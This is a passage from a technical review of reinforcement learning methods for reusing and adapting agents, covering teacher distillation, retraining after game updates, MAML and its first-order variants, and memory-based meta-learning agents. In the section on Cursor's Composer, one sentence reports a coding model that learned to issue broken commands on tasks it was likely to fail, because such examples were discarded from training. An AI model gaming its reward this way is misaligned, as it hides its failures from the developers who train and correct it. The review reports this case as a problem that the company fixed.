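3. The teacher's influence falls to zero, and the student continues with ordinary reinforcement learning.

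In the first two stages the student minimises

L = L_TD − λ_t · E[ Σ π_T(a | s) log π(a | s) ]

L_TD is the usual error between the student's value estimates and their bootstrapped targets. The sum is over actions, and the expectation E is over states. The second term is small when the student gives high probability to the actions the teacher prefers. (The published formula has a plus sign before λ_t, which must be a mistake, since it would reward the student for disagreeing with the teacher.) The student's policy π comes from its own values and gives higher probability to actions with higher Q(s, a).

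The weight λ_t controls how much the teacher influences the student. On Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues tied it to 1 − G/G_T, where G is the student's return and G_T the teacher's. This expression is 0.4 when the student earns 60% of the teacher's return and 0 when it has caught up. They removed the teacher entirely after 6 million frames. Reducing the teacher's influence matters because the teacher is imperfect. When they kept the weight constant in a separate test, the student surpassed its teacher but soon levelled off.

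In the main Atari experiment, the teacher was a DQN agent trained for 400 million frames, which took a week on one graphics processor. Students with the same design trained for only 10 million frames, with three runs on each of ten games. A student trained from scratch reached about 39% of the teacher's score. QDagger was the only one of six methods to surpass the teacher, and it did so in 75% of runs. Its average score beat the teacher's in seven of the ten games, including Breakout (278 against 234), but was lower on Space Invaders (6,892 against 7,614).

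The other methods failed. Pretraining the student on the teacher's stored data recovered about half of the teacher's score, and further play added little. Kickstarting, which worked best for Wołczyk and colleagues in NetHack, did well until the teacher's influence ended, and then its scores dropped. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that values learned partly by imitation are inconsistent with those ordinary value learning would produce.

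The savings were smaller but still useful when the student had a better design than its teacher:

- **Atari.** A larger network with a newer algorithm overtook its DQN teacher within 5 million frames. The same agent without a teacher needed 50 million extra frames, or 48 hours on one processor, to catch up with the taught version.
- **Locomotion.** The task was to make a simulated humanoid run. The taught student was ahead of an untaught one for the first 10 million steps, after which both reached about the same level. The untaught agent needed 10 to 12 more hours to draw level.
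- **Balloons.** The agent had to keep a simulated stratospheric balloon within 50 km of a ground station by rising and sinking into different winds. The teacher, Perciatelli, had trained for 40 days in an industrial simulator. After 50,000 episodes, or 10 to 12 hours, none of three agents trained from scratch matched it. One taught student matched it and another, with a memory, surpassed it, though each result rests on two runs.

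Plain fine-tuning sometimes worked even better. In the balloon task, a fine-tuned Perciatelli beat both students, probably because its original training had covered a wider region. On Atari, fine-tuning an old DQN agent for 20 million frames, with a newer optimiser and a lower learning rate, matched an agent trained from scratch for 400 million frames. But on the humanoid task, fine-tuning kept the old network, and performance collapsed with prolonged training.

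These figures leave out the teacher's training, which is reasonable only if the teacher already exists. More importantly for changes of goal, the Atari and humanoid experiments changed only the agent's design and kept the reward the same. Weaning would let a student abandon advice that a new reward had made wrong, but the experiments do not show how quickly.

### Recent games and products

Wang and colleagues measured how rule changes affect a trained agent, SpireZero, which plays *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that its developers are still revising. They trained a separate copy for each playable character. New cards don't require surgery on the network, because it looks up each card's name in a table with room for additions. One update lowered a character's win rate by 10 percentage points, almost entirely because it weakened one card. Further training restored the old win rate within three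 to five hours, using about 3% of the experience that training from scratch had required.

The next update rebalanced 40 cards for another character, whose win rate fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, or roughly 10 to 28 hours of training, the agent had regained only 10 of the 34 lost percentage points, no faster than when it first learned the character. Retraining time seems to depend more on how much of the agent's strategy a change affects than on whether the old weights are available, although two updates are few to generalise from.

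Reuse can also leave an agent with outdated habits. After the first update, the agent stopped choosing the weakened card. When the researchers restored the card's original rule, the agent ignored it for about 200 million decisions. Its preference for the card took 400 to 500 million decisions to recover halfway.

Electronic Arts has worked on making full retraining faster. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to position the goalkeeper in the football game EA SPORTS FC 25. Because they had to train inside the real game, they collected only about 120 steps per second. Reusing stored data, updating more often per step and concentrating on selected match situations cut a full run from four days to about 12 hours. If players find a weakness, developers can correct it by fine-tuning for two to four hours. But each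 round of fine-tuning raises the risk of forgetting, and a game in development changes daily, so developers may still need to retrain from scratch several times. Sestini and colleagues recommend dividing behaviour among small networks, so that a change affects only some of them.

Designers can sometimes change an agent's behaviour without retraining its network. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) adds a planner to GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent for the Gran Turismo games, to keep the car on the track without losing much speed. The planner uses the old policy and a model of how the car moves. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), this kind of customisation needed as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for a method that trains a correction by reinforcement learning. The planner has to run whenever the car drives, so some of the computation moves from training to use.

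Companies also keep training the same large language model when the reward changes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that began as Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Cursor trained it further on code and then by reinforcement learning, adding new rewards during the run when unwanted habits appeared. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor also trains Composer on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At first Cursor discarded examples with invalid commands, and the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The company corrected the reward and continued training the same model.

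Cursor has not published what these changes would have cost from scratch, so the saving is unknown. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives one of the few itemised costs. Adapting an agent to one new software environment took 225 training steps on eight high-end processors, and generation and evaluation cost about $138 per environment, excluding the processors. Reuse also has limits for Cursor. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the next version again started from Kimi K2.5, but that the company was also training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total computation.

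## Meta-learning a starting point for fine-tuning

The projects in the last section reused agents that had been trained only to play well, so if an agent was easy to update, that was a side effect. Designers can also train for this directly, by looking for weights from which a few gradient updates on a new task produce a good policy. The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Hoppmann and Scholz call it the foundational algorithm of its kind and list uses far outside reinforcement learning, from medicine to fault diagnosis in bearings.

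### How MAML works

Let J_i(θ) be the expected return in task i of a policy with weights θ. Meta-training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. In each task, play some episodes with the current starting weights, θ.
3. Use those episodes to take one gradient step, which gives adapted weights for that task: θ_i′ = θ + α∇J_i(θ)
4. Play new episodes in the same task with the adapted weights.
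5. Move the starting weights in the direction that raises the returns of the adapted policies: θ ← θ + β Σ_i ∇_θ J_i(θ_i′)

The gradient ∇J_i(θ) gives, for each weight, how fast the return rises as that weight increases. The step sizes α and β are small positive numbers. The agent doesn't know the dynamics, so it can't calculate the gradient exactly. Instead it uses a *policy gradient* estimate, which raises the probability of each action in proportion to the rewards that followed it. This estimate is valid only for the policy that collected the data, so step 4 needs new episodes.

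After meta-training, an agent needs only steps 2 and 3 for a new task, and it can repeat them as often as the designers allow.

Step 5 asks how the return of the *adapted* policy depends on the *starting* weights. By the chain rule,

∇_θ J_i(θ_i′) = (I + α∇²J_i(θ)) ∇J_i(θ_i′)

The last factor is the direction that would improve the adapted policy. The factor in brackets accounts for how changing θ also changes the inner step that leads to θ_i′. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and ∇²J_i is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Finn and colleagues describe this calculation as a gradient through a gradient.

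### A worked example

Two tasks and a single weight are enough to show what MAML looks for. The example uses losses, which should be low, so the steps subtract the gradient instead of adding it:

L₁(θ) = ½θ² and L₂(θ) = ½ · 9(θ − 10)²

The best weight is 0 for the first task and 10 for the second, whose loss is nine times as steep. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step moves the weight 10% of the way to its best value in the first task and 90% of the way in the second.

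Joint training, which minimises the sum of the two losses, ends at θ = 9, close to the optimum of the steep task. MAML minimises the sum of the losses after one step in each task, which is

0.405θ² + 0.045(θ − 10)²

and this is lowest at θ = 1. Before any adaptation, the summed loss is 45 at joint training's starting point and 365 at MAML's. After one step in each task it is 32.85 for joint training and 4.05 for MAML. MAML's starting point is about eight times worse before the step and about eight times better after it.

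The starting point matters little for the steep task, because one step from θ = 1 already reaches 9.1. The agent learns the shallow task slowly, so it has to start near that task's optimum. On the shallow task, an agent that started from 9 would need 11 steps to match one step from MAML's start. A good starting point can therefore score badly before adaptation, and designers who compare candidates by their initial scores may choose the wrong one.

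The answer also depends on the step size. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the MAML solution is about 8.8, almost the same as with joint training. In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) prove more generally for reinforcement learning that MAML's objective becomes the joint-training objective as the step size α shrinks to zero.

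### Why the second-order term is noisy

In the example, the second derivatives are known exactly (1 and 9), but a reinforcement learning agent has to estimate second derivatives from episodes. Each episode contributes the product of two sums over all its steps. This multiplies the randomness at each step by the randomness at every other step, so estimates from a few episodes vary widely.

Beikmohammadi and colleagues measured how much data it takes to estimate the Hessian. Several agents each acted in their own environment and shared weights, but not recorded experience, through a server. The agents had to steer towards goals on an arc, using a small policy network of 360 parameters, so the Hessian had 129,600 entries. Ten episodes were enough for the inner gradient and ten for the outer one. With up to 200 episodes for the Hessian, the median return after adaptation stayed near 0.2, and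 with 500 it was 0.39. With 1,000 it reached 1.51, but four of the ten runs still failed to train properly. A version that left out the Hessian reached 1.73.

A second source of noise is the starting weights' effect on which episodes the agent collects for its inner step, in addition to their direct effect on the adapted policy. *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2021) showed that an unbiased estimate has to include a term for this effect on data collection. The term sums contributions from all N inner episodes instead of averaging them, so its variance can grow in proportion to N. Collecting more episodes to make the inner step more reliable therefore makes the outer step less reliable.

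Tang proposed an estimate that is slightly wrong on average but varies much less. Its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, and its bias falls at least as fast as 1/√N. Tang also found that most earlier implementations already used some form of it, although their designers described them as unbiased. Beck and colleagues similarly judge that leaving out the correction sometimes harms meta-learning, but that the noise of the unbiased estimate is often the bigger problem.

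MAML can become unstable even on easy tasks. In *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), an agent had to push a ball to one of the four corners of a room and had three adaptation steps to find out which corner. Plain MAML learned quickly at first but later became unstable.

### First-order MAML and Reptile

The simplest remedy is to leave out the Hessian. *First-order MAML*, or FOMAML, replaces the factor in brackets with the identity matrix, so that the outer update becomes

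θ ← θ + β Σ_i ∇J_i(θ_i′)

First-order MAML (FOMAML) omits MAML's second derivatives but still takes the gradient at the adapted weights, so it differs from joint training. Finn and colleagues found that omitting the second derivatives made the network computation about 33% faster, with almost no loss of accuracy in image recognition. With one example per class, FOMAML classified 48.1% of images correctly and full MAML 48.7%. With five examples, both scored 63.1%. Finn and colleagues suggested that the accuracy is similar because ReLU networks are nearly linear over small regions, so most second derivatives are close to zero.

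The two-task example has large second derivatives, and there the approximation matters. FOMAML ends at θ = 5, midway between the two optima.

| Method | Starting weight | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 9 | 45 | 32.85 |
| FOMAML | 5 | 125 | 11.25 |
| MAML | 1 | 365 | 4.05 |

Beikmohammadi and colleagues prove that extra data cannot remove an error of this kind. It arises only when the tasks differ in curvature, as they do here, and it grows with α. They also measured it on a 5 × 5 grid where eight agents had different goal cells and they could calculate returns exactly. After one adaptation step, the value was 0.79 from the MAML start, 0.73 from the FOMAML start and 0.68 from a jointly trained start, against 0.24 for a random policy. But full MAML needed 30 episodes per update and FOMAML 20, and at an equal budget of 8,000 episodes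 per agent FOMAML was slightly ahead, by 0.73 to 0.71. The bias limits the final result, but with a modest budget, training may end before the bias matters.

*Reptile* is simpler still. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, train on one task for k ordinary gradient steps, call the result θ′, and then move the starting weights part of the way towards it:

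θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ)

Here ε is a number between 0 and 1. The method needs no second derivatives and no separate batch of data for testing the adapted weights. With k = 1 it is the same as joint training, so in the two-task example it ends at 9. With ten steps per task it ends at about 6.1, and as the number of steps grows it approaches 5.

Nichol and colleagues compared these methods by expanding their updates for small step sizes. To a first approximation, each update combines two directions. One lowers the average loss over all tasks, as joint training does. The other makes the gradients from different batches of the same task agree more closely, so that a step on one batch also helps on the next. With two batches per task, the weight of the second direction relative to the first is 2α for MAML, α for FOMAML and α/2 for Reptile. With k batches, each of these weights is k − 1 times its two-batch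 value.

Nichol and colleagues tested Reptile on sine curves of random height and phase. These curves average to a flat line at zero, so a network trained jointly on all of them learns to output zero. A network trained with Reptile also outputs roughly zero at first, but the two differ in how well they learn. After 32 gradient steps on ten points of a new curve, the Reptile network fits the whole curve closely. Nichol and colleagues also tested Reptile on image recognition, and Beck and colleagues report that others have since used it in reinforcement learning.

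### From running robots to robot arms

In 2017 Finn and colleagues tested MAML on two simulated robots, a flat "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The robots had to run in a set direction (forwards or backwards) or at a set speed, which varied from trial to trial. Training lasted up to 500 meta-iterations of 40 tasks each. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and most tests used 20 episodes per gradient step.

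When the cheetah had to run forwards or backwards, its average return was −51 with MAML's starting weights. One gradient step raised it to 293, a second to 313 and a third to 316. The first gradient step produced 94% of the improvement and took 4,000 environment steps. MAML also adapted faster than a policy pretrained on the same tasks and one with random weights. As in the two-task example, the initial return was low because the agent could not yet know which way to run, so it does not show that the starting point was bad.

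This result became the standard demonstration of the method, but it showed only that the cheetah could tell apart the two possible directions, both of which it had practised in meta-training. The speed tests were harder because the target could be any value from 0 to 2 for the cheetah and from 0 to 3 for the ant.

*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025) used tasks that differ much more. ML10 is part of Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm was trained on tasks such as opening a door, pressing a button and inserting a peg, then tested on five held-out tasks. The network had two layers of 100 units, as in the 2017 study, and training ran for 300 iterations of 20 tasks each, with ten episodes per task.

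The final success rate was 21.0% on the training tasks and 13.2% on the held-out ones. The averages hide large differences:

| Training task | Success | Held-out task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 80% | Close door | 42% |
| Close drawer | 55% | Sweep into a hole | 20% |
| Press button | 30% | Open drawer | 4% |
| Sweep | 25% | Place on shelf | 0% |
| Insert peg | 5% | Pull lever | 0% |
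| Basketball | 5% | | |
| Reach | 3% | | |
| Open window | 0% | | |

The two held-out tasks with the best results closely resemble training tasks; closing a door, for example, resembles opening one. Early in training, the arm did better on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks. Later the training score kept rising while the held-out score levelled off and fell slightly, which suggests that the starting weights were becoming specialised to the training tasks. Taking more gradient steps to adapt did not reliably help. Returns kept improving over three steps on closing the door, but on opening the drawer and placing an object on the shelf, the later steps improved returns little or lowered them. Atamuradov attributes this to meta-training that optimised performance after exactly one step.

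The study's weaknesses make it hard to tell how much of the failure is due to MAML. Its only baseline was an untrained network, so the study does not show whether another method would have done better with the same data. It also used little training, about 9 million steps before adaptation and perhaps as many again afterwards. By the same arithmetic, Finn and colleagues used up to 160 million steps for a cheetah that only had to run. The eight training tasks in the table average 25%, not 21%, so the overall figure may include tasks missing from the table.

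### Adapting without rewards

MAML's inner step needs rewards, which can be a problem outside the laboratory. A robot whose sensor has drifted may have no reliable measure of its performance. In *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Ada and Ugur (2024) combined MAML-style adaptation with a learned model of the environment so that the agent could adapt without rewards and from very little real experience.

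Their method builds on the earlier NORML. In the inner step, NORML replaces the reward-based estimate of how good an action was with a learned function of the state, the action and the next state. Meta-training, where rewards are available, shapes this function so that the step improves the policy. This approach can work because the goal is the same in every task and only the dynamics differ, so the agent can learn everything it needs from how the environment responds.

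Ada and Ugur added a second network and trained it on data left over from meta-training, so that it needed no new episodes. Adaptation to a new task then has four stages:

1. The agent plays one real episode.
2. The network condenses that episode into a short list of numbers that describes the dynamics.
3. Using this description, it predicts how the environment would respond to further actions, and so generates 24 imaginary episodes.
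4. The agent takes a gradient step on the one real episode and the 24 imaginary ones together.

They compared this with NORML and with an "oracle", NORML given 25 real episodes. In the first test, an agent had to reach a point on a plane while a hidden force field changed the direction of its movements. The average return was −1.02 for the new method, −11.49 for NORML with the same single episode, and −1.20 for the oracle. In the second test, the agent had to balance a pole despite a hidden error in the angle sensor. With five steps of real experience, the new method scored 424 and NORML 145.

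The third test was a two-legged walker with unknown mass, friction and joint damping. The new method's advantage was much less certain here: it scored 1,845, against 1,609 for NORML and 1,755 for the oracle, but the uncertainty on each figure was more than 300. All of these tests were in simulation. The approach could help the haulage firm on an icy morning, when the roads have changed but the goal hasn't. It can't help after a rise in fuel prices, because an agent that receives no rewards can't discover that its goal has changed.

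### Where the approach breaks down

A few gradient steps can't make up for large differences between tasks. Suppose that the two tasks in the worked example had the same gentle slope, with optima at 0 and 10. The best starting point would be 5 under both MAML and joint training, so meta-learning would gain nothing, and one step of size 0.1 would leave each task 4.5 away from its optimum. A step of size 1 would solve either task, but in the original example it would leave the steep task eight times as far from its optimum as it started, on the other side.

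Beck and colleagues report that some variants of MAML learn the step size, or a matrix that rescales the gradient, along with the starting point. Others adapt only part of the network, such as its last layer, which reduces overfitting when the tasks differ only slightly. When tasks differ as much as opening a window and inserting a peg, the agent probably needs many more gradient steps than MAML is designed for. It can take them because the inner loop is an ordinary policy gradient algorithm, which will keep learning in an unfamiliar task. But such algorithms have weak guarantees, and a single noisy step can leave the policy worse than before.

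The initial policy also has to explore well enough for the agent to identify the task. Suppose a goal lies somewhere on a circle and the agent receives a reward only when it gets there. If none of the first episodes reaches the goal, every return is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero and adaptation leaves the policy unchanged. Finn and colleagues avoided this in their navigation test by giving a reward at every step based on the distance to the goal, so any movement gave information about the goal's location.

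Meta-training can in principle teach the initial policy to explore. *MAME* (2019), a paper on exploration in MAML, separates the part of the gradient that improves the adapted policy from the part that gives the initial policy credit for the data it collected. But the second part makes the gradient estimate very noisy, and FOMAML leaves it out. The same weights also have to serve as both a policy for gathering information and a starting point for learning. NORML partly separates these roles by adding a learned offset to the weights during the inner step, so that the adapted policy can start some distance from the exploring one.

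An agent may not need to explore if its designers already know what has changed. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) proposes converting a natural-language description of the task directly into changes to the policy's parameters, with no new episodes or gradient steps.

Even with good exploration, the inner step needs a fair amount of data. Beikmohammadi and colleagues used FOMAML to train a starting policy on six goals and tested it on three held-out goals from the same arc. Before any adaptation, the policy earned a return of 1.53, compared with 0.27 for a random policy. A gradient step based on 20 episodes was too noisy to improve the return, but one based on 200 episodes raised it to 1.94. Training from scratch took roughly 2,000 episodes to reach 1.53. Most of the benefit therefore came from the starting policy itself, because the goals were close together and a policy that headed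 for the right region usually did well.

Two hundred episodes may be too many for a physical robot. A policy gradient estimate generally needs several complete episodes, so Beck and colleagues' robot cook, for example, might touch a hot stove several times before learning not to.

Meta-training itself still takes a lot of data and computation. MAML needs episodes from both before and after the inner step in every task, and each additional inner step requires another batch. The outer loop usually learns only from fresh data, so it can't reuse old episodes as SAC does. Calculating the exact gradient also means working backwards through every inner step, so Nichol and colleagues note that MAML is a poor choice for problems that need many inner steps. Beikmohammadi and colleagues used 90,000 episodes to train starting weights for a network of only 360 parameters, on a task of steering to a point.

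## Agents that adapt through memory

MAML adapts by taking gradient steps, which need many episodes on the new task to be reliable. An agent with a memory can adapt sooner, sometimes within its first episode. Its weights stay frozen after meta-training, but its network also takes in a record of recent observations, actions and rewards, so it chooses different actions as that record changes on a new task.

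Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as

π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), with θ fixed

where o_t is the current observation and C_t is the *context*, the record available at step t. They call this *in-context reinforcement learning* and suggest a test for it. Give the agent the same observation with two different contexts, and check whether its actions change in the way the contexts imply and earn more reward as a result. A network that receives its history but ignores it fails this test.

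### A network that learns a learning algorithm

The simplest design is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave such a network the environment's new state, its last action, the resulting reward, and a flag marking the end of an episode. They grouped training into *trials* of several episodes on one task. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same trial and resets when a new trial begins.

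An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over the trial. No input identifies the task, so the network can increase its reward only by using its early steps to find out which task it is in and its later steps to exploit that knowledge. This teaches exploration directly, which MAML struggles to do. The name RL² refers to using a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to train weights that act as a fast one.

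Duan and colleagues first tested this on rows of slot machines, each paying 1 with its own unknown probability. The agent has a fixed number of pulls and must balance trying machines against using the best one so far. The table compares its average winnings with those of random play and of the Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for this problem.

| Machines | Pulls | Random | Gittins index | RL² |
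|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² was clearly worse than the Gittins index only on the largest problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, and it then matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one the slow algorithm had found.

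In a harder test, the agent had to find a target in a maze that it saw only from the inside, with two episodes in each maze. In new mazes of the size used in training, its average path fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second. In larger mazes it fell from 180 to 152. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched for it again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

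### Inferring the hidden task

The hidden state of RL² has no prescribed meaning. Other designs separate identifying the task from acting in it, and they rely on a *belief*, which is a probability for each task the agent might be facing. Suppose that 20% of mornings are icy, and that a tap on the brakes makes a truck slip 90% of the time on ice and 10% on a dry road. By Bayes' rule, one slip raises the probability of ice from 20% to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%.

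An agent that acts on its belief can work out whether information is worth having. A *Bayes-optimal* policy tests the brakes only if the knowledge is likely to add more reward in the remaining time than the test loses. Researchers can calculate such a policy exactly only for very small problems, so they train networks to approximate one.

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, which represents the task as a short list of hidden numbers, z. A network converts each recorded step into a bell curve over possible values of z, and the product of these curves gives the agent's belief about z, which narrows as more steps agree. The agent then uses *posterior sampling*: it draws one value of z from this belief, acts for a whole episode as if that value were true, updates the belief with the new data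 and draws again.

PEARL also needed 20 to 100 times less meta-training data than earlier methods on six simulated control benchmarks. Its policy can learn from old experience in a replay buffer, as SAC does. The network that infers the task trains on recent data, which resemble what the agent will collect in a new task.

Posterior sampling can explore wastefully. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *VariBAD* with a 5 × 5 grid that has a hidden goal. A posterior-sampling agent guesses where the goal is, walks straight to that cell, then guesses again, often recrossing cells it has already visited. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the remaining cells in order and, from its second episode, does as well as an agent that knows the goal from the start. Posterior sampling takes six episodes to reach that level.

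VariBAD tries to learn the Bayes-optimal behaviour. A recurrent network reads the history up to step t, written τ_:t, and produces a belief q(m | τ_:t) over a list of task numbers, m. The policy receives the whole belief, including how uncertain it is, instead of one guess drawn from it. During meta-training, a second network, the decoder, uses m to predict every state and reward in the trial, including those still to come. In outline, training maximises

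E [ J + λ Σ_t ELBO_t ]

ELBO_t = E[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( q(m | τ_:t) ‖ q(m | τ_:t−1) )

The first expectation is over tasks, J is the expected return over the trial, and λ balances the two parts. The first term of the ELBO (evidence lower bound) is high when values of m drawn from the belief let the decoder predict the trial, τ, accurately. The second term penalises changes in the belief since the previous step, which discourages those that do not improve the predictions. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the policy and the belief with separate optimisers, because sending the policy's gradients through the belief network was usually unnecessary and slowed training. They discarded the decoder after meta-training. Without the decoder and the ELBO, the method is essentially RL².

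On the grid, VariBAD performed as well as the agent that was given the goal, starting from the third episode. Zintgraf and colleagues also tested it on simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed, or walk with unknown physical properties. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, though RL² learned more slowly and less reliably. VariBAD performed nearly as well as a policy that received the task as an input. PEARL performed well from the third episode, and two methods derived from MAML needed far more data.

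### Reading the whole history

A recurrent network compresses its history into a hidden state of fixed size and cannot recover details it has dropped. A transformer keeps the recorded steps themselves. Each time it acts, it assigns every stored step a weight and combines the steps using those weights, an operation called attention.

Transformers can also learn to adapt from recorded data alone. Algorithm distillation trains the network on the learning histories of other agents, so that it imitates their improvement. The decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict what an expert would do, given a new observation and a set of recorded steps from the same task.

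Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, applied the second method on a large scale. They collected 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating buildings. To generate the data, they added varying amounts of noise to the actions of expert agents and labelled each step with the action the expert would have chosen. The network has 928 million weights and can read about 4,000 steps at a time.

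Polubarov and colleagues tested the network on 46 held-out tasks, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0% and the expert 100%. When they supplied 2,500 steps of expert play, the network scored 102% in driving, 100% and 92% in two control domains, and 78% in managing energy for groups of buildings. When it started with an empty context and relied on its own experience, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains, but worse on two sets of manipulation tasks, one with a robot arm and one with a pair of robot hands.

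These results show that the network can handle new tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how much it learns during them. On the training tasks, it came close to the expert in its first episode in four domains. On the held-out tasks, increasing the demonstrations from 500 steps to 4,000 improved the score in three domains and made little difference in the other seven. Some of the held-out tasks are variations on training tasks, so a good general policy may already be nearly right for them. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the network explores poorly without demonstrations.

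DeepMind's Adaptive Agent instead learns through its own play. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in XLand 2.0, which generates 3D worlds and games for one or more players, with rules the agent has to discover. As in RL², the environment resets between attempts at a task but the agent's memory does not. The wide range of tasks is central to the design because an agent cannot prepare a separate strategy for every game. Hoppmann and Scholz trace this agent back to RL² and name two techniques that helped to scale it up: distillation, in which a new network learns from an old one (as in QDagger), and an automated curriculum, which selects the tasks to practise.

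Large language models already adapt to examples in their prompts, and researchers are now training them to explore as well. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model over several episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on other games, such as Mastermind. The games' rules differ so much that a strategy memorised for one would be of little use in another.

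### A memory that trains as the agent acts

A transformer's attention takes a lot of computation when its history is long. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the attention with a small neural network that serves as the memory and keeps training while the agent acts. The rest of the agent's weights stay frozen on a new task.

At each step, the agent turns its latest observation, action and reward into three lists of numbers: a key k, a label v and a query q. It then changes the memory's weights, M, by one gradient step that brings the memory's output for k closer to v:

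M_t = M_{t−1} − η ∇ ½‖f_M(k) − v‖²

Here f_M is the memory network and η is the step size. The agent then reads the memory by giving it the query. For a memory with a single weight that starts at 0, a key of 1, a label of 2 and a step size of 0.5, the first step moves the weight to 1, and a second step with the same key and label moves it to 1.5. The agent doesn't need to calculate a return for this update, because reward is only one of the inputs. Meta-training determines how the agent forms its keys, labels and queries, and therefore what it stores.

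The agent's memory resets at the start of each episode. Before each reset, the agent saves a summary of the episode, and in later episodes it uses attention to read these summaries. It therefore looks back over a handful of summaries instead of thousands of steps.

Najar and colleagues tested METTA on Meta-World, the set of robot-arm tasks on which MAML reached 13% in Atamuradov's test. On the held-out tasks of ML10 and the larger ML45, which has 45 training tasks, METTA succeeded more than 50% of the time and led the other methods by up to 40 percentage points. The agent had up to 25 episodes to adapt. The score is not directly comparable with Atamuradov's because the test procedures differed. All the methods in the new comparison had the same limited number of training steps, and the older ones used their default settings, so some might have done better with longer training.

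The benefit of training the memory during the episode depended on the task. Najar and colleagues switched off these updates but let the agent keep its summaries of earlier episodes:

- **A maze with a reward only at the goal.** Success on held-out mazes fell sharply.
- **Pushing an object to a hidden position.** Success in the first episode was much lower. It improved over the next 24 episodes but never caught up.
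- **ML10.** The updates made almost no difference.

On ML10, the agent can see the goal's position and only has to recognise which kind of task it is doing, so training the memory during the test contributed little to the high score. The summaries mattered more, because success on the held-out tasks stayed around 30% without them. Agents with two other kinds of recurrent memory also did clearly worse on these tasks.

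The maze results are better evidence for the method. After 1.5 million training steps, METTA visited 45% of the open cells and needed an average of 195 steps per episode. Two earlier transformer agents, TrMRL and ECET, visited 33% and 25% of the cells and needed 373 and 427 steps. TrMRL visited exactly the same cells in consecutive episodes.

### Driving unfamiliar cars

Some agents need only a short memory because the hidden part of the task shows up quickly. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) trained agents to race about 400 cars in Gran Turismo 7 and tested them on the 100 most unusual ones.

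SPARC trains two policies at once. One, the expert, receives the car's properties, such as its mass and wheel radius, and turns them into a short code. The other doesn't receive these properties, so it learns to predict the code from the last 50 observations and actions. This second policy drives the car after training. An earlier method, RMA, trains the two policies one after the other. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap on each track.

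| Track | Current observation only | History as plain input | RMA | SPARC | Car's properties as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 95.2 | 92.6 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| Nürburgring | 81.9 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |

Memory helped most on the 25-kilometre Nürburgring. On the short Catalunya track, the policy without memory finished with every car and was slightly faster than SPARC. A single policy can therefore handle many unfamiliar cars without adapting, and memory adds a smaller improvement.

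The last column shows that accurate information about the task can make a policy perform worse. The policy that received each car's properties had never trained on such unusual values, and on two of the three tracks it failed with more cars than the policy without memory.

Grooten and colleagues also tested the agents after an update to the game changed its physics. Without retraining, SPARC finished with more than 95% of the unfamiliar cars, compared with about 90% for the policy that received the cars' properties. OpenAI's developers, by contrast, had to continue training their Dota 2 agent after rule changes. But SPARC's history contains no rewards, so SPARC, like Ada and Ugur's method, can't detect a change of goal.

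### Where the cost goes

Agents with memory can adapt to a new task with little experience because most of their learning happens during meta-training. The table compares how much training some of these agents received with how much experience they use in a new task. The RL² figures are the maximum number of training rounds multiplied by the batch size, assuming, as is usual, that batch size is measured in environment steps.

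| Agent | Meta-training | Experience in a new task |
|---|---|---|
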